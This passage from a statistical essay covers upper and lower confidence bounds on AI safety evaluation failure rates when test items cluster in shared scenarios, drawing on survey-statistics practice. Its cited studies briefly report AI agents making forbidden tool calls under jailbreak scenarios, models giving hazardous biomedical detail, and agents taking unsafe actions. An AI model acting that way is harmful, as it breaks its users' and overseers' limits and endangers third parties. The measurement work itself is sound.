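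The evaluator can also remove the luck of the draw. For each candidate rate θ, the evaluator computes the chance of a count as low as the one drawn, then averages that chance over all possible draws. The average doesn't have the same 5 percent guarantee, because the draws share data, but twice the average does, however strongly the draws depend on each other. The evaluator therefore rules out every θ at which the average is 2.5 percent or less. This gives a bound of 19.5 percent, and every evaluator with these data would get the same result.

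### Bounds for averages between 0 and 1

It is also possible to work with the 30 values of F directly. They are independent, they lie between 0 and 1, and their mean is 0.043. In 1963 Hoeffding published an inequality for exactly this kind of average. Its best-known form gives the upper limit for C scenarios as

U = mean of F + √(ln(20)/(2C))

The 20 comes from the error rate of one in twenty. With 30 scenarios, the added term is 22.3 percentage points, so the limit is 26.7 percent. This is higher than the any-failure bound of 23.9 percent, even though it uses more of the data. The added term does not depend on the results, because it covers the case where scenarios vary as much as possible, with half of them failing completely. Even with no failures, the limit would be 22.3 percent, and getting it below 10 percent would take at least 150 scenarios.

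The same 1963 paper has a sharper form, which adapts to low averages. Writing f for the mean of F, the limit is the value of θ above f that solves

C × [f ln(f/θ) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − θ))] = ln(20)

For the invented data, the solution is 19.5 percent, which is a tighter bound than the any-failure method gives. When nothing fails, f is 0 and the equation reduces to (1 − θ)^C = 0.05, so the sharper form gives the exact bound for a clean run. A computer solves the equation instantly, so there is little reason to use the simpler form for rare failures.

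Betting bounds can improve on this a little. To test whether θ could be as high as some value m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that scenarios fail less often than m. After each scenario, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + c × (m − F)/(1 − m)

where c is the share of the money lost if every item in the scenario fails. If the true rate is m or higher, no such bet makes a profit on average, so the gambler's expected final amount is at most one unit. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 20 at most one time in twenty. If the gambler ends with 20 units or more, the evaluator rules out m. The upper limit is the smallest m ruled out in this way.

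With c = 0.8 and a test value of m = 20 percent, each of the 27 clean scenarios multiplies the money by 1.2. The fully failed scenario multiplies it by 0.2, the scenario with 2 failures leaves it unchanged, and the scenario with 1 failure multiplies it by 1.1. The final amount is 1.2^27 × 0.2 × 1 × 1.1, or about 30 units, which rules out 20 percent. At m = 18 percent the gambler ends with about 17 units, so 18 percent remains possible. The limit is 18.6 percent.

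The evaluator must choose c before seeing the results. With c = 1, a clean run gives the ordinary exact bound of 9.5 percent, but a single fully failed scenario loses all the gambler's money and leaves no useful bound. With c = 0.5, the bound is 22.2 percent for the invented data and 17.4 percent for a clean run. A value of 0.8 is close to the best choice for these data, but nobody could have known that in advance. An evaluator who is unsure can divide the starting money among several values of c and add up the final amounts, and the guarantee still holds.

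Betting also lets an evaluator check the result after every scenario and stop early, which would invalidate an ordinary exact bound. This is possible because, if scenarios are drawn independently and the true rate is m or higher, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of *ever* reaching 20 units.

### Modelling the correlation

The beta-binomial model instead assumes that each scenario has its own failure probability, that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, and that items within a scenario are independent once its probability is fixed. The model then has two parameters, the mean failure probability θ and the intraclass correlation ρ.

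For the invented data, the best-fitting values are θ = 5.6 percent and ρ = 0.75. To find an upper limit, the evaluator raises θ, refitting ρ at each step, until the fit is significantly worse, meaning that the log-likelihood has fallen by 1.35 (half the square of 1.645). The resulting limit is about 14 percent, well below Hoeffding's.

The extra precision comes from the assumed beta shape, and three failing scenarios are too few to test that assumption. The cutoff of 1.35 is also a large-sample approximation. For a run with no failures, the same procedure gives a limit of 4.4 percent, well below the 9.5 percent that holds under any dependence. Full correlation is the extreme case of the beta-binomial model, so the procedure's limit can fall below the true rate too often even when the model is correct.

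Buehler's limit fixes this second fault. Before the run, the evaluator ranks all possible results from best to worst, for example by the total number of failures. For each θ, a computer then searches for the value of ρ that maximizes the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one. If that maximum is 5 percent or less, the evaluator rules out θ.

For 13 failures, the worst case is ρ = 1. Scenarios then fail completely or not at all, so the total is a multiple of 10, and a total of 13 or fewer means that at most one scenario failed. The limit is therefore the exact bound for 1 failure in 30, or 14.9 percent. The guarantee holds in finite samples if the beta-binomial model is right.

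If scenario failure rates don't follow a beta distribution, the limit can be slightly too low. Suppose 14.7 percent of scenarios fail on all ten items and another 4 percent fail on exactly one. No beta distribution describes this population. Its true failure rate is 15.1 percent, and 13 or fewer total failures occur in just over 5 percent of evaluations, which is too often to rule this population out. A limit based on the total must therefore be at least 15.1 percent to cover every possible population. It need not exceed 19.5 percent, the limit from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every population.

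Exact bounds can also require a lot of computation. Thirty scenarios with 0 to 10 failures each can produce about 848 million different sets of counts. Ranking results by their total keeps the calculation small, but finer rankings don't. *Accurate Confidence Intervals for Proportion in Studies With Clustered Binary Outcome* (Shan, 2020) describes exact Buehler limits as computationally intensive for clustered data and replaces the full calculation with importance sampling, which estimates probabilities by reweighting simulated results. Shan found that these limits almost always had the intended coverage, and that ranking results by an approximate Wilson score worked best. *Confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for a single proportion* (Short, 2019) proposes a simpler clustered Wilson interval, corrected for counts being whole numbers. In simulations with few observations, its coverage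 was closer to the stated level than that of existing methods when clusters had at least five measurements. The interval is still an approximation, so it gives a safety claim less protection than a bound with a proof.

The table compares the upper limits for the invented data and for a clean run on the same 30 scenarios.

| Method | 13 failures in 300 | No failures | Is the 5 percent limit on errors guaranteed? |
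|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound on items | 6.8 | 0.99 | No |
| Clustered standard error | 9.8 | 0 | No |
| Beta-binomial fit | about 14 | 4.4 | No |
| Buehler, ranked by total failures | 14.9 | 9.5 | If the beta-binomial model is right |
| One random item per scenario | 14.9, 19.5 or 23.9 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Betting with c = 0.8 | 18.6 | 11.6 | Yes |
| Hoeffding, sharper form | 19.5 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Any failure in a scenario | 23.9 | 9.5 | Yes |
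| Hoeffding, simple form | 26.7 | 22.3 | Yes |

The sharper Hoeffding bound seems the best default for a safety claim because it needs no random draw or tuning and holds under any dependence within scenarios. Betting requires an extra choice, but is worth using if the evaluator expects some failures or wants to stop early. All of these comparisons assume that scenarios have equal weight.

### Lower limits

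Sometimes an evaluator needs to show that a system fails *at least* a certain share of the time, perhaps to justify delaying a release. The any-failure count can't be used directly for this, because the item failure rate is never higher than the scenario failure share and may be much lower. Three failed scenarios in 30 give an exact lower limit of 2.8 percent on the scenario failure share, but the item failure rate could be below that limit.

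Suppose 20 percent of scenarios contain a failure, and in each of those exactly one item in ten fails, so the item failure rate is 2 percent. In 96 percent of evaluations, at least three of the 30 scenarios would contain a failure, and the evaluator would then claim a minimum item failure rate of 2.8 percent or more, which is above the true rate.

Dividing the lower limit by the number of items per scenario fixes the problem. A scenario with any failure has at least one failed item in ten, so the item failure rate is at least a tenth of the scenario failure share, and the lower limit becomes 0.28 percent. We can also count only scenarios in which every item fails, since the item failure rate can't be lower than their share. One such scenario in 30 gives a lower limit of 0.17 percent. Betting in the other direction, on scenarios failing more often than m, gives 0.45 percent if the gambler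 risks 5 percent of the money on each scenario. Drawing one item per scenario also works, but here the limit could be 0.17, 1.2 or 2.8 percent depending on the draw.

The division also applies to Claude 2. If one bad response in five was enough for a flag, the rate per response is at least a fifth of the rate per prompt. Kaur's interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent per prompt then becomes 0.07 to 3.09 percent per response. This interval is wide, but the published counts support it.

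### Two papers with repeated runs

Researchers who run the same test case several times face this problem even if they write no variants. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) studied whether a language model gives a definite answer when its evidence is incomplete. Each task shows a small table with one missing value, which the model can look up with a single tool call. The instructions forbid guessing. Bronder ran 256 task templates twice each, with different random seeds, on the open model Qwen3-32B. The model gave an unsupported answer in 33 of the 512 responses.

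The 33 failing responses came from 31 templates, 29 of which failed on only one of their two runs. Bronder's exact one-sided limits on the failure rate, 4.75 and 8.52 percent, treat all 512 responses as independent. This assumption appears to have had little effect on the limits, because the correlation between two runs of the same template is about 0.06, which gives a design effect of only 1.06. Picking one run per template would typically leave 16 or 17 failures in 256 and an upper bound of 9.3 to 9.8 percent. The any-failure method would give an upper bound of 16 percent, because it counts the 29 templates that failed on one run as complete failures.

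Bronder did count each template once for another result. After the model gave an unsupported answer, he replayed the conversation and supplied evidence that disqualified the answer, and the model withdrew it in all 33 cases. Counting each template once lowers the exact lower limit on the withdrawal rate only slightly, from 91.3 percent (33 of 33 cases) to 90.8 percent (31 of 31 templates), because just two templates appear twice.

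It matters more for the second model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, which gave no unsupported answers in 512 responses. Bronder reports an upper limit of 0.58 percent, but counting the 256 templates instead of the responses doubles it to 1.16 percent. Without any failures, the data can't show whether runs are correlated, so the larger figure is the one to trust. Both figures concern templates from two families of artificial tasks, and Bronder limits his conclusions to the setups he tested.

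Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, pooled many more runs per scenario. They tested whether AI agents that refuse a harmful request in words also refrain from carrying it out with their tools. The tests covered six regulated fields, such as finance and law, with seven jailbreak scenarios in each. Each of the 42 scenarios was run three times for every combination of two wordings and three levels of monitoring, which gave 18 results per scenario and about 756 for each model and system prompt. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden tool call in 80 percent of its results (exact two-sided interval, 77 to 83 percent).

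That interval treats the 756 results as independent. If the correlation within scenarios were 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 80, and the interval would run from roughly 71 to 89 percent. The same model's rate ranged from 49 percent in infrastructure to 98 percent in employment, which suggests that the correlation is substantial. Applying the sharper Hoeffding bound to averages from 42 independent scenarios would give an upper limit of about 37 percent for the rate of forbidden tool calls, compared with 23 percent from the pooled interval.

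In comparing system prompts, Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that repeated runs are dependent. Of 18 planned comparisons, 16 were significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the tests understate the standard errors because of this dependence. They therefore kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, which cut each group from about 252 results to 84, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons remained significant, including all six between the neutral prompt and one that stressed safety. The other three had the smallest effects.

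This check removes the correlation between repeated runs, though the 84 results still include two wordings of each scenario. Each model faced the same scenarios under every system prompt, so a hard scenario lowers the rate under both prompts being compared, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. The large effects of the safety prompt are therefore better supported than the narrow intervals around each model's rate.

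## How health statisticians adjust the exact bound for clusters

Government health surveys have the same structure as a safety evaluation with shared scenarios. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey examines about 5,000 people a year, all from the 15 counties it visits that year. Neighbours tend to have similar incomes, diets and doctors, so these people provide less information than 5,000 drawn separately from the whole country. Each county corresponds to a scenario, and each person to an item.

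The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which runs the survey, must decide which of its percentages are reliable enough to print. Since 2017 it has used a version of the Clopper-Pearson interval that adjusts for clusters. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out the rules.

### The Korn-Graubard interval

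Graubard and Korn (1998) introduced the adjusted interval in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*. Binomial limits don't apply to survey data, and intervals based on a normal approximation work badly when few people have the condition. Graubard and Korn keep the binomial formula but replace its two input counts. They applied the method to HIV prevalence and cocaine use.

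NCHS's *Reliability of Estimates*, a tutorial for users of the survey, gives the steps. For a one-sided 95 percent upper limit on a failure rate, they are:

1. Estimate the variance of the observed rate p̂ from the differences between clusters, and divide it by p̂(1 − p̂)/n. The result is the design effect.
2. Divide the number of items n by the design effect to get the effective sample size.
3. Multiply the effective sample size by (t₁/t₂)², where t₁ and t₂ are the 95 percent quantiles of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and with the design's own degrees of freedom. The latter are the number of clusters minus the number of strata, the groups from which the survey draws its clusters separately. If the result exceeds n, use n. Call this number n\*.
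4. Set x\* = p̂ × n\* and take the 95 percent quantile of Beta(x\* + 1, n\* − x\*).

The last step computes the ordinary exact bound, using x\* and n\* in place of the number of failures and the number of items. Both can be fractions because a beta distribution's parameters can be fractions. The third step is needed because the design effect is an estimate, and a poor one when there are few clusters. A t distribution with few degrees of freedom has a larger quantile, which makes n\* smaller and raises the limit.

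In the invented evaluation, 13 of 300 items failed, 10 of them in one of the 30 scenarios. The standard error of the failure rate is 3.38 percentage points with clustering and 1.18 without it, so the design effect is 8.3 and the effective sample size is 36.3. (The clustered standard error is slightly above the 3.3 points from Miller's formula because survey software multiplies the clustered variance by 30/29.) With one stratum, there are 29 degrees of freedom. The t correction is (1.650/1.699)², or 0.943, which lowers the effective sample size to 34.2 and gives an adjusted failure count of 1.48. The upper bound is the 95 percent quantile of Beta(2.48, 32.74), which is 15.2 percent.

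That bound is more than twice the 6.8 percent bound that treats all 300 items as independent. It is close to Buehler's 14.9 percent, which assumes a beta-binomial model, but well below the 19.5 percent from the sharper Hoeffding bound, which holds under any dependence within scenarios.

Hoeffding's inequality is rather loose, so the gap to its bound doesn't show that 15.2 percent is too low. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends the Gaffke interval, which extends Clopper-Pearson to averages of values other than 0 and 1, and describes its coverage as guaranteed at every sample size. To compute its upper limit, the evaluator adds an imaginary scenario that fails completely, then gives all 31 scenarios random weights that sum to one, with every set of weights equally likely. The limit is the 95th percentile of the weighted failure rate. For the invented data this comes to 15.8 percent,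 only slightly above the Korn-Graubard limit. If the guarantee holds, the Gaffke limit is a better default than the sharper Hoeffding bound.

### When NCHS prints a percentage

NCHS computes a two-sided 95 percent interval for every survey percentage and then applies a sequence of checks. The relative width is the interval's width divided by the estimate.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Sample size or effective sample size below 30 | Suppress |
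| Interval at least 30 percentage points wide | Suppress |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, relative width above 130 percent | Suppress |
| Fewer than 8 degrees of freedom | Send to a reviewer |
| Observed proportion of exactly 0 or 1 | Use the actual sample size, and send to a reviewer |
| Everything else | Print |

The minimum effective sample size excludes estimates from large samples that contain little independent information. In one worked example, Parker and colleagues use records of 411 medical visits for cancer of the colon or rectum. An estimated 12.4 percent of these visits were to primary care offices, but the design effect was about 18 and the effective sample size only 22.4, so NCHS would suppress the estimate. For breast cancer, 1,006 visits had an effective sample size of 22.3.

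The 30-point limit on interval width excludes estimates too imprecise to be useful. For example, medical specialists received 53.4 percent of the colon and rectum visits, but the interval ran from 36.5 to 69.8 percent, a width of 33.3 points. The agency's earlier criterion would not have suppressed this estimate, because its standard error was only 15 percent of its value and the cutoff was 30 percent.

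For small percentages, the old criterion was too strict. An estimated 0.5 percent of non-Hispanic white children had elevated blood pressure, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.6 percent. The standard error was more than half the estimate, but the interval still shows that the condition is rare. NCHS therefore ignores relative width when the interval is at most 5 points wide. When the interval is between 5 and 30 points wide, NCHS uses relative width to identify estimates that are much smaller than their intervals, such as 2.0 percent for non-Hispanic Black children, where the interval ran from 0.3 to 6.4 percent. *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, 2022) reports that the new rules generally led NCHS to print more estimates than before.

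The check on degrees of freedom is needed because the design effect and the interval both depend on an estimated variance, which can come out low by chance and make the interval misleadingly narrow. Under favourable conditions, the standard error of that estimate is about √(2/d) times the variance, where d is the number of degrees of freedom. At d = 8 that is 50 percent. A two-year cycle of the nutrition survey has 30 clusters in 15 strata, which leaves 15 degrees of freedom for most national estimates. Groups who live in only some of the sampled counties have fewer. Non-Hispanic Asian adults aged 60 and over had 7, so their estimates went to a reviewer even though they passed every other check.

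These thresholds are conventions. NCHS later wrote similar rules for rates, setting the minimum effective sample size at 10 and the maximum relative width at 160 percent, and keeping the threshold of 8 degrees of freedom (*Evaluation of the National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards*, 2023).

The evaluation with 13 failures passes the first two checks. Its two-sided interval runs from 0.3 to 17.6 percent, a width of 17.3 points. But that width is about four times the estimated failure rate of 4.3 percent, so NCHS would suppress the failure rate. The width is only 18 percent of the pass rate, so NCHS would print "95.7 percent passed", with a footnote that the complement may be unreliable. The agency accepts this mismatch because suppressing both numbers could hide important information. A developer who followed the same rule would publish the pass rate and omit the failure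 rate, which matters more in a safety evaluation. It would make more sense to omit the estimate and print the upper limit of 15.2 percent, which is informative even if the estimate isn't.

### Coverage in simulations

NCHS's *Statistical reliability of estimates* describes the Korn-Graubard approach as generally conservative, meaning that a 95 percent interval contains the true value more than 95 percent of the time. This has been proven for the Clopper-Pearson interval with independent items, but not for the adjusted interval with clustered items. The evidence for the adjusted interval comes from simulations, in which researchers draw many samples from a known population and count how often the interval contains the true value.

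In simulations they described as limited, Graubard and Korn found that the adjusted exact intervals had better coverage than intervals based on the normal distribution, a logit transform or a Poisson approximation. The simulated clusters had 10 or 100 members. Statisticians in New Zealand wanted to use the method for a 1999 survey in which about 0.5 percent of adults were pathological gamblers. According to *Confidence Intervals for Proportions Estimated from Complex Sample Designs*, they worried that the original results might not apply because their survey had small clusters and very uneven weights.

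In *Evaluating Confidence Interval Methods for Binomial Proportions in Clustered Surveys*, Dean and Pagano (2015) simulated a standard vaccination survey design with 30 clusters of 7 people, which is close to the size of many safety evaluations. They compared seven kinds of interval, each with and without a correction for degrees of freedom, and found that the correction mattered. The Wald interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, often fell short of its stated coverage. When the intraclass correlation was high and the true proportion was below 10 percent or above 90 percent, Clopper-Pearson and the Agresti-Coull interval (a Wald interval with about two successes and two failures added to the data) did best. In other settings, Clopper-Pearson was wider than necessary. Safety evaluations with shared scenarios usually have rare failures and often have a high correlation, so these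 results support the Korn-Graubard approach.

Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They wanted better intervals for the American Community Survey, which still uses Wald intervals. They simulated surveys that drew whole clusters of equal size from several strata, varying the cluster size, the share of clusters drawn and the differences between strata. They tested Wald and seven alternatives, including Clopper-Pearson, and computed each with three estimates of the effective sample size. When the data were clustered and the design effect came from the simple variance formula, all eight intervals contained the true proportion less often than they should.

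For intervals that work well on independent data, Franco and colleagues traced the problem mainly to uncertainty about the effective sample size. The 13-of-300 data show how severe this can be. If the scenario with 10 failures had instead had none, the evaluation would have had 3 failures in 300, the design effect would have dropped from 8.3 to 1.6, and the Korn-Graubard limit would have dropped from 15.2 to 3.4 percent. In a population where one scenario in 30 fails on all ten items, one in 30 fails on two and one in 30 fails on one, the true rate is 4.3 percent. A draw of 30 scenarios includes none of those that fail on all ten items 36 percent of the time, and most of those draws give a limit below 4.3 percent. The limit is therefore too low in more than a quarter of repetitions. The t correction can't prevent this, because it depends only on the number of clusters and not on how uneven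 the failures are.

Franco and colleagues got better coverage by estimating a single intraclass correlation for all strata and computing the design effect from it. A shared correlation is unrealistic, but the estimate varied less from sample to sample, and in their simulations this more than made up for the bias. Pooling the correlation also helped more than the degrees-of-freedom corrections. An evaluator with several categories of scenario could do the same.

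Franco and colleagues recommend either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. At the effective sample size of 36.3, these give one-sided upper limits of 13.7 and 14.3 percent for the 13 failures, and Clopper-Pearson without the t correction gives 14.7 percent. But Franco and colleagues wanted two-sided intervals with accurate coverage and moderate width, whereas a safety claim needs an upper limit that is rarely too low. *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009) points out that good one-sided limits can be harder to construct because the distribution of an estimated proportion is skewed. The higher Clopper-Pearson limit therefore seems the safest of the three.

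### Exact bounds on an effective sample size

Kaur's reporting template rules out putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, as NCHS does, because the formula needs a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size is usually not a whole number. Kaur calls using an effective sample size in a binomial formula a first-order heuristic. She recommends either a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations, a regression method that allows for correlation within clusters.

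The lack of a guarantee is a more serious objection than the fractions. Franco and colleagues use fractional sample sizes without rounding, and the beta formula gives sensible limits for them. But the proof for the exact bound relies on the binomial probability of each possible count, and no such distribution applies to x\*, which depends on a variance estimated from the same data. Survey statisticians don't claim a guarantee. Kott, Andersson and Nerman, in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, even call the corresponding Wilson interval ad hoc. The two sides therefore disagree about whether good coverage in simulations is enough.

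The adjustment can be enough when failures are spread over many scenarios. In Bronder's tests of Qwen3-32B, where 31 of the 256 templates had a failure, the Korn-Graubard limit is 8.6 percent, barely above the exact bound computed from all 512 responses. With so many failing templates, no single template can change the design effect much.

The design effect is undefined when a run has no failures. In the email evaluation with 300 clean items, the estimated variance and p̂(1 − p̂) are both 0, so the design effect is 0 divided by 0. The NCHS rule in this case is to use the actual sample size, which gives a one-sided limit of 0.99 percent, the same as for 300 independent items. This limit includes no adjustment for clusters, so it gives no protection against scenarios that fail on every item.

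The fallback does less harm in a health survey than in an AI evaluation. In many of the examples from Parker and colleagues, the effective sample size is at least a third of the actual one, and in some it is larger, which is why NCHS caps it. Correlations in AI benchmarks can be as high as 0.90, which can make the effective sample size much smaller. NCHS also sends every estimate of zero to a reviewer, who may suppress it, but software has no such safeguard. According to SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, this widely used program for survey data computes Wald-type limits by default, and both limits are zero when there are no failures.

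The simulations can't settle the matter either, because Franco and colleagues excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero. Their coverage figures apply only to samples where the design effect could be computed. That leaves out runs with no failures, which are the result the developer hopes to report in many safety evaluations.

Kaur's alternatives have trouble here as well. Generalized estimating equations with the usual logistic model have no finite estimate when nothing fails. A beta-binomial model can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, although her template lets the developer state an upper limit on it instead. Once the developer has assumed a value for ρ, both sides can compute a bound for the 300 clean items:

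| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Exact bound on the effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The method Kaur rejects gives the higher limit at every intermediate correlation, and it is also safe when scenario failure rates don't follow a beta distribution. Suppose the true rate equals the limit in the third column, the assumed ρ is right, and items are independent once a scenario's failure probability is fixed. Then the chance of a run with no failures is at most 2.6 percent at ρ = 0.1, 4.0 percent at 0.5 and 4.9 percent at 0.9, whatever the distribution. The beta-binomial bound is lower because it assumes a beta distribution, and it can be too low if that assumption is wrong. For example, at ρ = 0.5, if 7 percent of scenarios fail half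 the time and the rest never fail, the true rate is 3.5 percent. That is above the beta-binomial limit, yet 11 percent of evaluations would have no failures.

The third column depends on ρ being right. An evaluator who can't defend a lower value has to assume ρ = 1, and both methods then give the 9.5 percent bound, which holds under any dependence.

One failure in the 300 items is hardly better than none, because the estimated design effect is then 1.00 whatever the true correlation. The Korn-Graubard limit is 1.6 percent, while the Gaffke limit is 9.8 percent and the sharper Hoeffding bound is 10.9 percent. The NCHS rules don't catch this case, because they set no minimum number of events and require review only for exact zeros. One example from Parker and colleagues is an estimate that 0.04 percent of fathers aged 35 to 44 who live with young children never play with them. It is based on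 one father out of 587, and NCHS would print it under the rules. A safety evaluator with so few failures should use a bound based on the scenarios, and keep the Korn-Graubard limit for runs in which many scenarios have failures.

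## Benchmarks with twelve to twenty-four clusters: are there enough?

Many AI safety benchmarks have fewer clusters than the 30 in a two-year cycle of the US nutrition survey, and they lack an equivalent of the survey's check on degrees of freedom.

Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, tested whether language models reveal hazardous biomedical information. The benchmark has 24 scenarios, four in each of six domains. Each scenario has 20 prompts, which combine four framings with five wordings, so there are 480 items. A response fails if it gives detailed technical information. Zhu and colleagues computed two-sided 95 percent intervals by resampling whole scenarios, and the width of each interval implies a rough intraclass correlation:

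| Model | Failures in 480 | Rate (percent) | Interval (percent) | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44 | 9.2 | 3.1 to 16.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 103 | 21.5 | 13.8 to 29.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 176 | 36.7 | 24.8 to 49.0 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 236 | 49.2 | 43.3 to 54.6 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 307 | 64.0 | 54.6 to 73.1 | 0.2 |

Claude's interval, for example, corresponds to a standard error of about 3.5 points, while 480 independent prompts would give 1.3. The design effect is therefore about 7, so the 480 prompts give about as much precision as 70 independent ones. The implied correlation differs more than tenfold between models that answered identical prompts. An evaluator who uses another model's correlation, even from the same benchmark, could therefore be far off.

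Suppose a future model passed all 480 prompts. The exact upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.62 percent if the developer counted prompts and 11.7 percent if it counted scenarios. Only the scenario-based bound is safe to rely on, so a perfect score on this benchmark could not support a claim that the failure rate is below 10 percent.

Claude had no failures in three of the six domains, with 80 prompts in each. For one such domain, counting prompts gives an upper bound of 3.7 percent on the failure rate, but the 80 prompts came from four scenarios, and counting scenarios gives 52.7 percent. Even that bound is somewhat too low, because a reader would pick out these domains after seeing that they had no failures.

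Zhu and colleagues say their intervals reflect variation across the core scenarios, not across all possible misuse requests. The intervals are wider than necessary for a claim about these 24 scenarios alone. They are right for a claim about biomedical misuse in general only to the extent that the scenarios resemble a random draw, but experts wrote them to cover distinct objectives.

### What the cluster bootstrap can't see

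For each of 10,000 replicates, Zhu and colleagues drew 24 scenarios with replacement, kept all 20 prompts from each, and recomputed the failure rate. Their interval spans the middle 95 percent of these rates. The method's main attraction is that it preserves the dependence within scenarios without modeling it.

A bootstrap replicate can contain only scenarios from the original data. If none of them failed, every replicate has a failure rate of zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, however many replicates you draw. If 5 percent of all possible scenarios always fail and the rest never do, a random sample of 24 includes none of the failing ones 29 percent of the time, and the bootstrap upper limit is then zero.

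*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reports such intervals for AI agents tested on simulated email, chat, calendar and document services. The agents attempted each of 44 tasks five times, and 24 of the tasks were about safety. Li and colleagues resampled whole tasks, so the task is the cluster. When the agents had no instructions for using the services, five of the six models took no unsafe action, and the paper gives their rate of unsafe actions as 0 percent with an interval from 0 to 0. Treating each of the 24 safety tasks as one observation gives an upper bound of 11.7 percent.

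The clean results are also weak evidence of safety, because these agents succeeded on at most 8 percent of the ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues point out that the agents were safe only because they couldn't act. When given instructions and a set of working rules, the same six models took unsafe actions in 7 to 23 percent of safety runs.

A single failure barely improves the bootstrap. In BioDisclose, one of Claude's 480 responses reached the most severe grade, a complete procedure. If we bootstrap that result, 36 percent of replicates leave out the scenario with the failure and few include it more than three times, so the one-sided 95 percent limit is 3 in 480, or 0.6 percent. The sharper Hoeffding bound is 12.7 percent.

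Even when failures are common, bootstrap intervals are too narrow with few clusters. This is partly because the bootstrap measures spread around the sample's own average, which shrinks the variance by a factor of (C − 1)/C for C clusters. Unlike a t distribution, it also doesn't allow for error in that variance. If cluster averages are roughly normal, together these effects make a two-sided 95 percent interval about 7 percent too narrow with 24 clusters, 15 percent with 12, and 37 percent with 5.

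A shortfall of about 7 percent in the bootstrap interval's width is enough to change one of the BioDisclose results. The interval for the difference between Gemini and DeepSeek runs from 0.4 to 24.0 points, which excludes zero. Zhu and colleagues also ran a permutation test on the same 24 scenario differences and got a p-value of 0.056. (They corrected for ten comparisons with Holm's method, which leaves the largest p-value unchanged unless a smaller one exceeds it after correction, so 0.056 is also the uncorrected value.) Widening the interval by about 7 percent makes it include zero, in agreement with the test.

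Running the same ClawsBench tasks more times would narrow its confidence intervals only slightly. The interval widths for agents with full instructions imply correlations between roughly 0.3 and 0.9 across repeated runs of a task. With a correlation of 0.5 and a true unsafe rate of 20 percent, 24 tasks with five runs each give a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. Thirty runs per task, the number Li and colleagues used in a pilot, would reduce it only to 5.9 points. Using 48 tasks with five runs each would reduce it to 4.5 points and take a third as many runs as 24 tasks with thirty runs each.

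### Twelve repositories of very different sizes

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software repair tasks, draws on twelve code repositories, one of which supplies 46 percent of the tasks. Tasks from the same repository share code and conventions, so a system that does poorly on one may do poorly on others. As a related precaution when training a controller for coding agents, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, removed every training task whose repository owner also owned a repository in SWE-bench Verified.

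If we treat each repository as a cluster, there are twelve clusters, but they are unequal in size. The effective number of clusters is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. The largest repository has a share of 0.46, so it contributes 0.46², or 0.212, to that sum. The other eleven add at least 11 × (0.54/11)², or 0.027, which is their contribution when they are equal in size. The effective number is therefore at most 1/0.238, or about 4.2.

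This number also determines a valid bound. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, studies how to choose a cutoff, such as a score that 90 percent of pupils fall below, from data that come in clusters. One of the proofs carries over directly to failure rates. If cluster j has mⱼ items, its number of failures lies between 0 and mⱼ, however the items depend on one another. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the total falls s or more below its expected value:

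P(total ≤ expected total − s) ≤ exp(−2s²/Σmⱼ²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5 percent and dividing s by the number of items n gives an upper limit for the item-weighted failure rate:

U = observed rate + √(ln(20)/(2C\*)), where C\* = n²/Σmⱼ²

C\* is the effective number of clusters. When all clusters are the same size, it equals the actual number, C, and the formula becomes the simple Hoeffding bound. The added term is 5.5 percentage points for 500 independent items, 35.3 for twelve equal clusters, and 59.7 for 4.2 effective clusters.

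When nothing fails, a direct calculation gives a smaller upper limit. Suppose a safety evaluation had this structure, with the eleven smaller repositories equal in size. If the large repository fails completely with probability 90 percent and each of the others with probability 6.1 percent, the average item failure rate is 44.7 percent, and a clean run still occurs 5 percent of the time. No other set of probabilities gives a higher average with the same chance of a clean run, so 44.7 percent is the upper limit. With twelve repositories of equal size, the upper limit would be 22.1 percent.

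Weighting the repositories equally would bring the effective number of repositories back to twelve. The bound would then apply to a different failure rate, so the evaluator should choose this weighting before the run and for a reason other than getting a smaller bound.

C\* depends only on cluster sizes and gives a guarantee, which an effective sample size does not automatically provide, as Noonan also warns. The effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. In one of Noonan's tests, about 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents gave as much precision as 217 independent sentences for a cutoff at the median and 621 for a cutoff at the 95th percentile. A correlation measured for mild failures may therefore be wrong for severe ones.

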